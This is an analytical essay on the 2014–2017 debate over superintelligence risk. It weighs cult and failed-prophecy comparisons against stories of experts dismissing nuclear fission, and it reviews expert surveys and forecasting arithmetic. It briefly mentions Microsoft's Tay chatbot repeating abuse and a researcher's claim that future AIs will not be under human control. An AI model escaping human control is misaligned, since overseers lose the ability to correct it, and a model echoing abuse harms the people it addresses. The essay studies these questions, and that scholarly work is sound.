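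The chapter ends with four errors: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, the fatalist's belief that nothing can be done, and the messianic belief that one person or group has a unique role in saving the world. Bostrom is not a fatalist by this test, since his book is about what people should do first. The messianic error is a more serious worry for a small group that believes it is working on the most important problem in history. Hughes adds that a person can avoid all four errors and still have good reason to be very pessimistic, and he calls the anxiety of the Cuban missile crisis "entirely warranted".

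He also cites Kevin Kelly's 2007 point that most predictions of electronic transcendence fall within the expected lifetime of the person making them, which suggests that people choose dates based on hope. If this is a sign of bias, Bostrom shows less of it than most, because he thought the surveyed experts gave too little probability to late dates.

### Floridi's two churches and the 2016 debate

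In his Aeon essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the comparison its best-known label, the "Church of Singularitarians", for people who believe in "true AI" and an intelligence explosion. He also assigned disbelievers to a "Church of AItheists" and said that both faiths were mistaken. Because he described both sides as churches, the label can't help anyone decide between them.

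Floridi's essay shows that some of the religious language came from people worried about AI. He quotes Musk, who said of AI that "we are summoning the demon" and went on to mention the pentagram and the holy water. Floridi's own evidence about machines was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and removed 16 hours later because it was repeating the abuse users had fed it. This was an argument about current technology, and its strength didn't depend on the comparison to churches.

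In the same month, Lanier and Hughes debated the motion "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence" in New York. Lanier and the writer Andrew Keen spoke for it, and Hughes and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt spoke against it. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Just Technology* (Baer, 2016) reports that Lanier divided AI into the engineering and the storytelling, "perhaps the religion of it". He was milder than he had been on Edge, and said that neither was necessarily good or bad. He also said that nobody knows what a field of research promises. Physicists had just observed gravitational waves, for example, and no one could say whether that would ever lead to anti-gravity devices.

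By that standard, nobody can promise immortality or safety. The motion concerned what AI would do for people, so Lanier was again using the religion comparison against hopes for AI. *Don't Trust People Who Worship Technology*, an opinion piece that took his side, also attacked utopians.

### Leaders, money and closed groups

When people call a movement a cult, they usually mean that it has social features such as a charismatic leader, appeals for money and a closed community. Some of this was on record by 2017. Geraci lists several transhumanist organisations and notes that Kurzweil and Minsky served as directors. The online forum Yudkowsky founded drew many of its first members from transhumanist mailing lists, and MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, found recruits and donors there. So the people who feared AI overlapped with the people Geraci studied, and some of them gave money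 to an organisation that said it was trying to avert a catastrophe.

Fundraising is weak evidence, since ordinary charities do it too. Better evidence would be that members had to cut off their families, or that nobody could criticise the leader. Neither Lanier nor Cegłowski presented such evidence. The most popular post in the history of Yudkowsky's forum at the time is evidence against the resemblance, because it was an assessment of his institute by GiveWell, an outside charity evaluator.

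Beth Singler, a Cambridge researcher who had written a book on a New Age movement, drew on first-hand observation. Her Aeon essay *fAIth* (2017) begins at a gathering where she had been watching a young man with "Theologian" scrawled on his name badge. According to its summary, the keenest believers in AI are "aggressively secular" but talk in an "eerily religious" way. This is evidence that they used religious language, as Musk already had when he spoke of a demon, but it doesn't show how a group controls its members.

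In November 2017 the press reported that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, had founded a church devoted to AI. He thought that machines might one day see people as pets. An opinion piece in The Next Web (2017) objected that a machine without desires would not care whether people were "good dogs or bad ones". Levandowski and Bostrom both expected machines to outrank humans, but Bostrom wanted people to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone built it, and a church that worships one has little reason to work on that problem. The church shows that some people are prepared to treat AI as a god. It would be evidence about AI risk concern only if the people who worshipped AI were largely the same people who worried about its risks, which nobody in these exchanges had shown.

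### What happens when a prophecy fails

In the standard American example of a failed prophecy, followers of William Miller, a lay student of the Bible, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Christ did not return that day, but some of the movement's offshoots, such as the Seventh-day Adventists, still flourish. The standard explanation for this kind of survival comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

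Festinger and his fellow psychologists studied Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. In their account, the group showed little interest in recruits before the prophecy failed. When no saucer came, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and the members eagerly told the newspapers. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with what they have seen. He argued that committed believers relieve it by converting others, and the psychologists thought this explained the Millerites as well.

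Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is convenient for critics of AI forecasts. Bostrom himself admitted that the expected arrival of intelligent machines had receded by one year per year, and critics can use dissonance to explain why people still believed the machines were coming.

The story now looks doubtful. The University of Michigan unsealed Festinger's papers in early 2025, according to Bunk, and the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compared them with the book and with UFO magazines of the time. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954 its main organiser, the physician Charles Laughead, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors. The book says that apparently none printed it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did.

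Thomas Kelly also found that the psychologists treated similar events differently. In early December a cemetery-plot salesman visited Martin's house, and she and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book uses the first conversation to portray a group that hardly recruited and the second to portray one that recruited hard.

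The worst finding is that the psychologists helped to cause the behaviour they reported. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out, which left her in tears. He then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that she "brightened up fantastically" and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. Thomas Kelly writes that Martin afterwards recanted and the group dissolved.

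Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, says in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the focus on recruiting is narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954. He also doubts that flaws in one study seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Thomas Kelly answers that only continued belief in the particular prophecy would support the book. The Debrief found Martin's retraction less clear-cut than Kelly suggests, since she said at one point that the promised lifting-up might have been spiritual.

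Research on other groups matters more here than the dispute over Martin. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses. In each case, a failed prediction either did not increase recruiting or reduced it. He also argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive because surviving groups are easier to find. Of the five groups that one influential review used as examples of survival, two had fallen apart at once, a third lost many members, and Kelly could not establish what became of a fourth.

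If failed dates usually weaken a sect, then the expectation of advanced AI, which outlasted decades of missed dates, was less like a sect's prophecy than readers of Festinger would suppose. It may have lasted because computers kept improving, whereas nothing happened between 1844 and 1845 to encourage the Millerites. But its survival doesn't make the forecasts good, and people can cling to an idea for ordinary reasons such as their careers.

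Both sides of the debate had trusted the book *When Prophecy Fails*. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the new findings, points out that Yudkowsky relied on the book in an essay on how groups become more extreme when their doubters leave. It also notes that Festinger and his colleagues made a dramatic prediction of their own that failed when they tested it.

### Counting failed prophecies

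In January 2010 a contributor to Yudkowsky's forum argued that belief in a coming singularity belonged in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. The contributor said this class was huge and had a success rate of zero, a base rate that Lanier and Cegłowski never supplied.

Many of the replies proposed other reference classes. One person pointed out that farming and the Industrial Revolution had each brought a new world. Another put the contributor's doubts in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and said this class also had a success rate of zero. The same person then said it was the contributor's move in "Reference Class Tennis", a dispute in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own and neither gives reasons for preferring it. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, another discussion on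 the forum, includes the advice to stop the game and "look inside the thing itself".

Some replies did give reasons. One was that base rates work well for Christmas shopping because past trips resemble the next one about as much as they resemble each other, but no such set of cases exists for a forecast twenty years ahead. Another was that people reject perpetual motion because physics rules it out, not because every attempt has failed. Someone also suggested collecting a data set of old long-range technology forecasts, which would have settled more than any of the arguments.

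One participant in these discussions complained that people who appeal to the outside view usually mean that what has never happened never will, and added that Szilard seemed to have heard the same thing. The participant was using the Szilard comparison to answer a claim about failed prophecies, several years before Russell wrote for Edge.

The figure of zero is too low even if the contributor's list was perfect. After any number of failures the next attempt might still succeed, and the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for how likely that is. Suppose that each prophecy has the same unknown chance p of coming true, and that before looking at any cases we treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of N failures in a row is (1 − p)^N. The best estimate for the next case is the average of p, weighted by how well each value predicts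 those failures (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

∫ p(1 − p)^N dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/((N + 1)(N + 2)) ÷ 1/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 2)

Ten failures give 1/12, or about 8%, and two hundred give 1/202, or about 0.5%. With s successes among N cases, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(N + 2).

The result depends heavily on what goes into the list. In an invented example, a critic who lists 200 religious prophecies, all false, gets 0.5%. Someone else counts only technological warnings that came with a physical mechanism, finds eight, all false, and gets 10%. A third person lists ten predictions that society would change completely, counts two as correct because of farming and industry, and gets 3/12, or 25%. The highest answer is about fifty times the lowest, and the formula provides no way to choose between the lists. The size of a single list also depends on how predictions are counted. The Jehovah's Witnesses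 predicted the end several times, so they might count as one failure or as one for each date.

The starting assumption is also not a natural one for the end of the world. With no cases at all, the rule gives a probability of 1/2, so the first prophet would have an even chance of being right. After 200 failures, it still gives an expected total of about half a success for the next hundred prophets. Anyone who finds this absurd already has reasons other than the count of past failures to think such prophecies unlikely.

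It is also hard to say when a prediction has failed. Hughes reports that the writer Vernor Vinge expected self-willed AI to emerge by 2023, with either apocalyptic or millennial consequences. No such upheaval came, so that prediction clearly failed. But Bostrom called superintelligence "somewhat likely" within the century, so his forecast cannot be judged for a long time. The Next Web (2016), replying to an earlier article by Floridi, said that something not having happened yet "doesn't rule out the chance that it will".

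A predicted disaster can also fail to happen because people acted on the warning, but a simple count of predictions would still record a false alarm. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements, some people bought guns and generators, and the day was unremarkable. Many analysts believe the repairs prevented serious failures, though how much of the spending was necessary is still disputed.

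### Why nobody records an extinction

If a prediction of human extinction came true, no one would be left to record it, a further problem that one of the 2010 replies mentioned in passing.

Suppose that people on each of a thousand planets receive ten separate warnings of extinction over their history, and that each warning has a 10% chance of being right. A planet survives all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so about 350 planets still have historians, all of whom find that ten warnings out of ten failed. If the warnings were never right, all thousand planets would survive, and their historians would find the same record. Laplace's rule would give both groups a 1/12 chance that the next warning is right, even though about two-thirds of the planets in the first case died out. Among people who are alive to read it, the record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two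 cases.

Someone might still take their own survival as evidence that such warnings are usually wrong, because nearly three times as many planets survive in the harmless case. Philosophers disagree about whether that inference is sound, and a list of failed prophecies adds nothing to it either way.

The bias does not apply to every failed prediction. If Christ had returned in 1844, or a flood had covered North America in 1954, there would have been witnesses, so Miller's and Martin's failures count in full. So do failed predictions of wars, famines and epidemics that would have killed many people but not all. A critic can fairly use these cases to show that people who announce disasters are often wrong. But these cases give a poor estimate of how often extinction warnings are right, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

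## 2016 and 2017: expert surveys against past expert errors

In the years after Bostrom's book, writers on both sides of the superintelligence debate cited AI researchers but disagreed about how far the researchers' opinions should reassure anyone. The nuclear comparison was used mainly in this dispute, because Rutherford and Fermi were also experts and had underestimated the prospects for nuclear energy.

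### Alexander's list

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (May 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander, whose essay on being too easily persuaded was later used by Cegłowski, complained that the objection to concern about AI risk kept changing. Around 2007, people told him to come back when someone other than internet crackpots shared the concern. After Hawking, Musk and Gates voiced it, people told him that real AI researchers knew better. Articles that made this argument kept quoting the same few sceptics, such as Andrew Ng of Baidu and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

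Alexander replied with a list of a dozen prominent AI scientists who had repeatedly gone on record about a near singularity or an extreme risk. Russell came first, with his remark from Edge about the twenty-four hours between Rutherford and Szilard. The list also included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning, who said that future AIs "will not be under our control". Hans Moravec was on the list too, because Alexander's criteria covered hope as well as fear. Geraci had compared Moravec's promises of uploading with ancient apocalypses, so a critic could have cited Moravec in support of the religion comparison.

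A list like this proves that some experts hold a view, but not how many. The same is true of its much larger successor, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, whose signatories call reducing that risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

Alexander thought the two camps were closer than rival lists suggested. LeCun himself had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". In Alexander's view, the camps disagreed about when to start preparing but hardly at all about when human-level AI would arrive. In Stuart Armstrong's collection of AI predictions, people worried about AI did not generally give earlier dates than the sceptics, and Armstrong himself gave the latest date.

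One reader objected that many astrophysicists believe in life on Mars because optimists choose that field, and that belief in superintelligence among AI researchers is no more surprising. Alexander replied that people could distrust AI researchers as biased, but not if they also distrusted outsiders as ignorant, because then they would never trust anyone. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be untrustworthy. That is possible, but anyone who thinks so can't take reassurance from the views of Ng and LeCun either.

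### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to measure expert opinion with a survey instead of relying on lists of experts. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with long and significant records in the field. Its one question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than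 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The last two groups made up 92.5% of the replies, and he concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell was one of the 54, and he did consider superintelligence a threat. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer. Etzioni had never asked the Fellows about danger. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about it, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

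The two professors also said that people can't ignore a danger just because it is distant, and gave climate change as their example. Proponents had used the same example in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), and wanted to start safety work early because they thought it would take several decades.

Etzioni's categories also obscured when Fellows expected superintelligence and how likely they thought it was to come early. A Fellow who saw a 40% chance of it within 25 years, but thought a later arrival more likely, would have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who expected it in the year 3000. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni could as easily have run the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

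Near the end, Dafoe and Russell cited Rutherford and Szilard as a warning against claiming that a powerful technology will never arrive. They were replying to the 20 Fellows who answered "never". The warning does not apply to the 54, whose answers they had already shown to be compatible with their own view.

It is hard to say which answer Rutherford would have chosen in a survey like Etzioni's. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors quote him as saying that people were "not likely ever to be able" to produce atomic energy commercially. But Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". It also names Bohr, Einstein, Robert Millikan and Isidor Rabi as physicists who shared his doubts. If they did, a poll of leading physicists in the early 1930s might have produced results rather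 like Etzioni's, and the precedent would not rest on Rutherford alone, though it would still concern only one technology.

Dafoe and Russell can consistently cite one survey of experts and also recall how badly experts can fail, if expert opinion is too unreliable to rule a danger out. A person who wants precautions only has to show that the danger is not negligible, while Etzioni had to show that it was negligible. But the Rutherford story also gives reason to doubt Bostrom's 15% figure, because researchers who can be wrong about whether a machine will ever exist can also be wrong about what it would do.

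Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his article had offered. He did not mention Rutherford or Russell's answer to the survey.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the most use of past expert errors, in his October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.) He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

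Yudkowsky's explanation is that people check how others are reacting before they show fear. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings, everyone can leave without embarrassment. He argued that no event would make it similarly acceptable to act on AGI, so anyone who waits for a clear signal before working on safety will wait too long. Etzioni later proposed some signals, which the forum post *new article from oren etzioni* lists as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, limited versions of the Turing test and programs that formulate their own learning problems. Yudkowsky had predicted that if one person wrote such a list, the next person's would be completely different.

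Yudkowsky uses historical examples to argue that even people about to make a breakthrough may think it is far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939, according to Yudkowsky, Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one himself. Yudkowsky believed that Fermi had also said, a year later, that power from fission was fifty years away if it was possible at all. He admitted that he had "neglected to keep the citation", so this third example should carry no weight.

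He claimed that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. People also said that flight was decades away when it was, so an expert's "decades away" has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that a technology is either near or far. Since the best-informed group makes the breakthrough, a survey of ordinary researchers measures the opinions of people who know less than that group does.

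Two anecdotes cannot establish such a ratio. Suppose 95% of experts say "decades away" when a technology really is decades away. If 60% also say it when the technology is two years off, the ratio is about 1.6, and their opinion should reassure us only slightly. If 10% do, the ratio is 9.5, and it should reassure us a good deal. The Wright and Fermi anecdotes are consistent with either percentage. A reader on the web forum MetaFilter immediately made this complaint in a thread with the same title as Yudkowsky's essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), objecting that he had told a couple of stories "with no discussion at all of how typical or not this actually is".

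Another of the essay's readers explained how a good forecaster could end up in Wright's position. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty rolls, and should still expect twenty just before the roll that succeeds. If an invention has a 1-in-50 chance of arriving each year, the correct forecast is always fifty years, and the chance that it comes within two is

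1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

On this model, Wright made no mistake but was surprised, as one such forecaster in twenty-five would be. The model supports Yudkowsky's point that a sincere, accurate forecast of fifty years does not rule out two years, but it also means that his examples need not be expert errors. The model fits badly if there are many separate problems to solve, because an expert could then watch the number of unsolved problems fall.

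### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky's figure for Fermi comes from a conversation at Columbia early in 1939, which Szilard recounted about twenty years later. Szilard had asked Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might release neutrons and that this could lead to bombs. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and so of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying. Szilard is the source for both men's words, and he was recalling an argument in which he had turned out to be right.

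Yudkowsky's number agrees with Szilard's, since a 10% chance of success is a 90% chance of failure. But "90% confidence that it was impossible" wrongly suggests that Fermi, like Rutherford, was denying the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington. His student Herbert Anderson told the American Institute of Physics that as soon as Fermi got back, he wrote the necessary experiments on a blackboard, and that the most important was to see whether neutrons came out. A colleague whom Szilard visited in Washington recalled for Web of Stories that at the end of January nobody knew whether they did. This could not be worked out from theory. Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons on 3 March.

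One outcome can't show that Fermi's 10% was the wrong figure, since a forecaster who gives ten possibilities a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen. Rabi objected to calling 10% remote when the consequence might be death, but he did not say the number was too low. Because his objection is sound even if the number was exactly right, it is a better argument for early work on AI risk than the one Yudkowsky drew from the same conversation, which requires the experts to be wrong.

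Fermi was slower to take the bomb seriously. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, writes that Fermi needed another two years to believe that anyone could build one. In the spring of 1941, Mark Oliphant found that Fermi "had no interest in atomic bombs" and only wanted to know whether a reactor would work.

Szilard's recollections contain a better example of expert error than either of Yudkowsky's. He had spent five years looking for a chain reaction and knew more about the problem than anyone. By late 1938 he had tested indium, his latest candidate, and it had failed. He gave up the idea, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. Two chemists in Berlin were discovering fission at about the same time. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled the withdrawal by telegram.

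### The record of AI forecasts

Another MetaFilter reader asked, "Hasn't AI had the exact opposite problem?" and said people had been calling AI ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. A third suggested that people would know AI had arrived when it brought them a working fusion plant.

The best count of past predictions available at the time supports those who pointed to expert errors. The predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's study, which Brooks had cited, tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. By 2017, all such predictions made before about 1990 had failed. LeCun, who had seen the consequences for research budgets, wrote in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades.

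Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions is a better reference class than flight and fission because the predictions concern AI itself and the two set out to collect all of them, including forgotten ones. But the experts did no better than anyone else, so the collection counts against Brooks's estimate that AI is centuries away as well as against promises of AI in twenty years.

AI researchers had sometimes been too pessimistic about particular tasks. A MetaFilter commenter who had taken an AI degree nearly twenty years earlier recalled that the field then doubted a program would beat even a competent Go player within decades. DeepMind's AlphaGo had since beaten the best players. Yudkowsky described a conference panel whose members agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After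 a silence, two panelists answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later there was a breakthrough on the schemas, though the score stayed below 80%.

The forecast that best fits this record came from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who told David McAllester, one of the researchers on Alexander's list, that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years.

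### The surveys from 2016 to 2026

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017), published in May, reported a larger survey than Etzioni's. Grace and colleagues wrote to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within about 45 years. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

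The answers varied so much that they are hard to use as forecasts. Researchers from Asia gave an aggregate date 30 years away and those from North America 74, while seniority and citations made no difference. Yet according to AI Impacts, more than half of the respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with a typical colleague. Grace and colleagues also asked a random subset when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same question, and the answer was over 120 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that the experts were being asked for something they could not estimate. The gap may have a more ordinary cause. This subset had first dated a series of increasingly difficult jobs and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.

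AI Impacts, which Grace founded, repeated the survey three times. It took the fourth round in December 2024 and published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates by which each round put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 50%:

| Survey taken | Researchers | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
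| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The expected date came 19 years closer in eight years, rather than receding by a year each year. The largest jump was between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. This makes it harder to argue from the old record that the date will always recede, although a wave of enthusiasm would produce the same pattern. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations remained, with a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2098.

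Survey results may depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 responded, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But the most advanced companies now publish less, so the survey probably reached too few of their staff. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. Yudkowsky would expect this, because the best-informed people work at the companies. But people who believe in explosive growth may also be keener to work there.

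In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a question similar to Etzioni's. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 12.7% thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with 67.5% of the Fellows in 2016. Another 5.9% thought it already existed. The sample was small and much less eminent than Etzioni's, so the exact percentages mean little, but a drop that large is unlikely to be all noise. Just over half thought AGI still needed a fundamental discovery, the situation Russell's story about Szilard was meant to illustrate.

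AI Impacts also asked the question that Etzioni had left out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The audience at that event, held at Harvard, gave a mean of 50.5%, so the estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2024 round the researchers' mean was about 18% and the median 10%, according to Portfolio. These figures are not measured frequencies, and by Armstrong and Sotala's evidence the researchers may have no special skill at producing them. Still, the 2024 median of 10% is the figure that Fermi called remote and Rabi did not. Fermi could test his estimate within weeks, using a gram of rented radium and a block of beryllium, but AI researchers have no comparable experiment.

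## Why neither comparison answered the other

From 2014 to 2017, people on both sides made historical comparisons, sometimes within days of each other, but they nearly always argued against different opponents. The table lists the main exchanges.

| Date | Who used which comparison | Target | Did it answer the other comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov 2014 | Lanier: religion | The story that AI is becoming a superior form of life | No; Russell had not yet commented |
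| 18 Nov 2014 | MIRI: neither | Claims by Smolin, Pinker and Kelly | No; it mentioned Lanier only over his drones |
| Later in Nov 2014 | Russell: Szilard | Brooks's estimate of centuries | No |
| May 2015 | Alexander: Szilard, quoting Russell | The claim that real AI researchers were not worried | No |
| 29 Oct 2016 | Cegłowski: religion | Bostrom's argument and the people it persuades | No; his nuclear example was the burning atmosphere |
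| By 2 Nov 2016 | Dafoe and Russell: Szilard | Etzioni's survey, especially the answer "never" | No |
| 13 Jan 2017 | MIRI: Szilard, in half a sentence | Cegłowski's charge of AI cosplay | In part |
| Oct 2017 | Yudkowsky: Fermi and the Wright brothers | Waiting for experts to agree | No |

### Believers and deniers

Both comparisons can be right, because the religion comparison is about the people who give a warning and the Szilard comparison is about the people who dismiss it. Something like faith may motivate the people who fear superintelligence, and the experts who reassure everyone may still be as wrong as Rutherford was. In MIRI's reply to Cegłowski, Graves made half of this point with a proverb: "just because you're paranoid doesn't mean that they're not out to get you".

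Critics used religion partly as a debunking argument. Cegłowski said that arguments about superintelligence appeal to religious instincts and are therefore hard to uproot once they take hold. If so, this explains why people believe them, but it can only cancel the evidence that their belief provides. Suppose a listener would normally multiply the odds of a danger by 5 on learning that many intelligent people worry about it. If the debunking argument succeeds completely, those people would worry just as much about an imaginary danger, so the listener should leave the original odds unchanged but has no reason to lower them.

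A base rate sets the starting odds that a prophecy is true. The Szilard comparison could in principle change those odds, but not by much. By Laplace's rule, a list of 200 false prophecies gives the next one about a 0.5% chance of being true. Adding Szilard to the list as a single success raises this to 2/203, or about 1%. Even that small increase depends on whether he belongs on the list, which is doubtful because he had no sect and promised no salvation.

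### An example with invented numbers

Suppose historians collect 20,000 warnings of disaster, of which 1% were true, so the prior odds that a warning was true are 1 to 99. Half of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones had an apocalyptic form, promising, for example, a new world or the rescue of a chosen few. Experts dismissed 60% of the true warnings and 95% of the false ones. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

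| Warnings | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
| Apocalyptic in form | 100 | 17,820 | about 0.56% |
| Apocalyptic in form and dismissed by experts | 60 | 16,929 | about 0.35% |

The same calculation in odds multiplies the prior by one likelihood ratio for each sign:

1/99 × 0.5/0.9 × 0.6/0.95 ≈ 1/282

In the whole collection, experts dismissed 120 true warnings and 18,810 false ones. Szilard's would be one of the 120. His story shows that experts sometimes dismiss true warnings, so a dismissal doesn't prove a warning false. But it doesn't change the number of false warnings they dismissed. Dismissal would be evidence that a warning is true only if experts dismissed true warnings at a higher rate than false ones, which here means more than 95% of the time. Russell never claimed that they do, though a reader who hears only Szilard's story could easily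 get that impression.

In this example, a listener learns much more when experts take a warning seriously than when they dismiss it. Experts take 40% of the true warnings seriously and only 5% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. A warning that sounds apocalyptic but that experts take seriously has about a 4.3% chance of being true, twelve times what it would be if they had dismissed it. If the real numbers are similar to these, both sides had good reason to argue over Etzioni's survey.

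The last row of the table depends on the two signs being independent, meaning that experts dismiss apocalyptic warnings no more often than other warnings, both among true warnings and among false ones. This is doubtful, since experts may dismiss a warning partly for how it sounds. Suppose they dismiss 90% of true warnings that sound apocalyptic and 30% of other true warnings, and that the figures for false warnings are 98% and 68%. The overall dismissal rates are still 60% for true warnings and 95% for false ones. But for a warning that sounds apocalyptic, dismissal now has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92, so it lowers the probability from 0.56% to 0.51% rather than to 0.35%.

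The two comparisons overlap when experts reject a warning because it sounds like a cult's. Counting both the resemblance and the rejection as evidence against the warning then counts the resemblance twice. The British physicists who turned Szilard down had similarly mixed motives, and only some concerned his physics. But Brooks based his estimate of centuries on reasons from robotics, so his dismissal was separate evidence. It is a similar mistake to set the prior from a list of failed religious prophecies and then lower it again because the warning sounds religious.

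Together the two signs reduce the odds by a factor of a little less than three. A technical argument with a likelihood ratio of 100 would more than offset them, raising the probability from 0.35% to about 26%. Szilard's story does not resolve Cegłowski's doubt that people can recognise such an argument, because it concerns experts' mistakes rather than how well anyone else can judge.

### Opponents, venues and rewards

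The logic does not fully explain why neither side answered the other, since people often reply to arguments that don't affect their own. A simpler reason is that most of these writers were responding to someone else, as the table of exchanges shows. Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni appeared within four days of Cegłowski's talk, but they were writing for readers of a technology magazine, while he was addressing web developers in Zagreb.

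Both comparisons appeared in one discussion on Edge.org, so different venues cannot be the whole explanation. Brockman's 500-word limit may have mattered there, and Russell spent most of his words on badly specified goals. In its own response, MIRI set itself the narrow task of restating what it and Bostrom's institute usually argued, because it supposed that some commenters had not had time to read Bostrom's book and were responding to arguments they had heard elsewhere. Answering a charge about the psychology of believers was outside that task.

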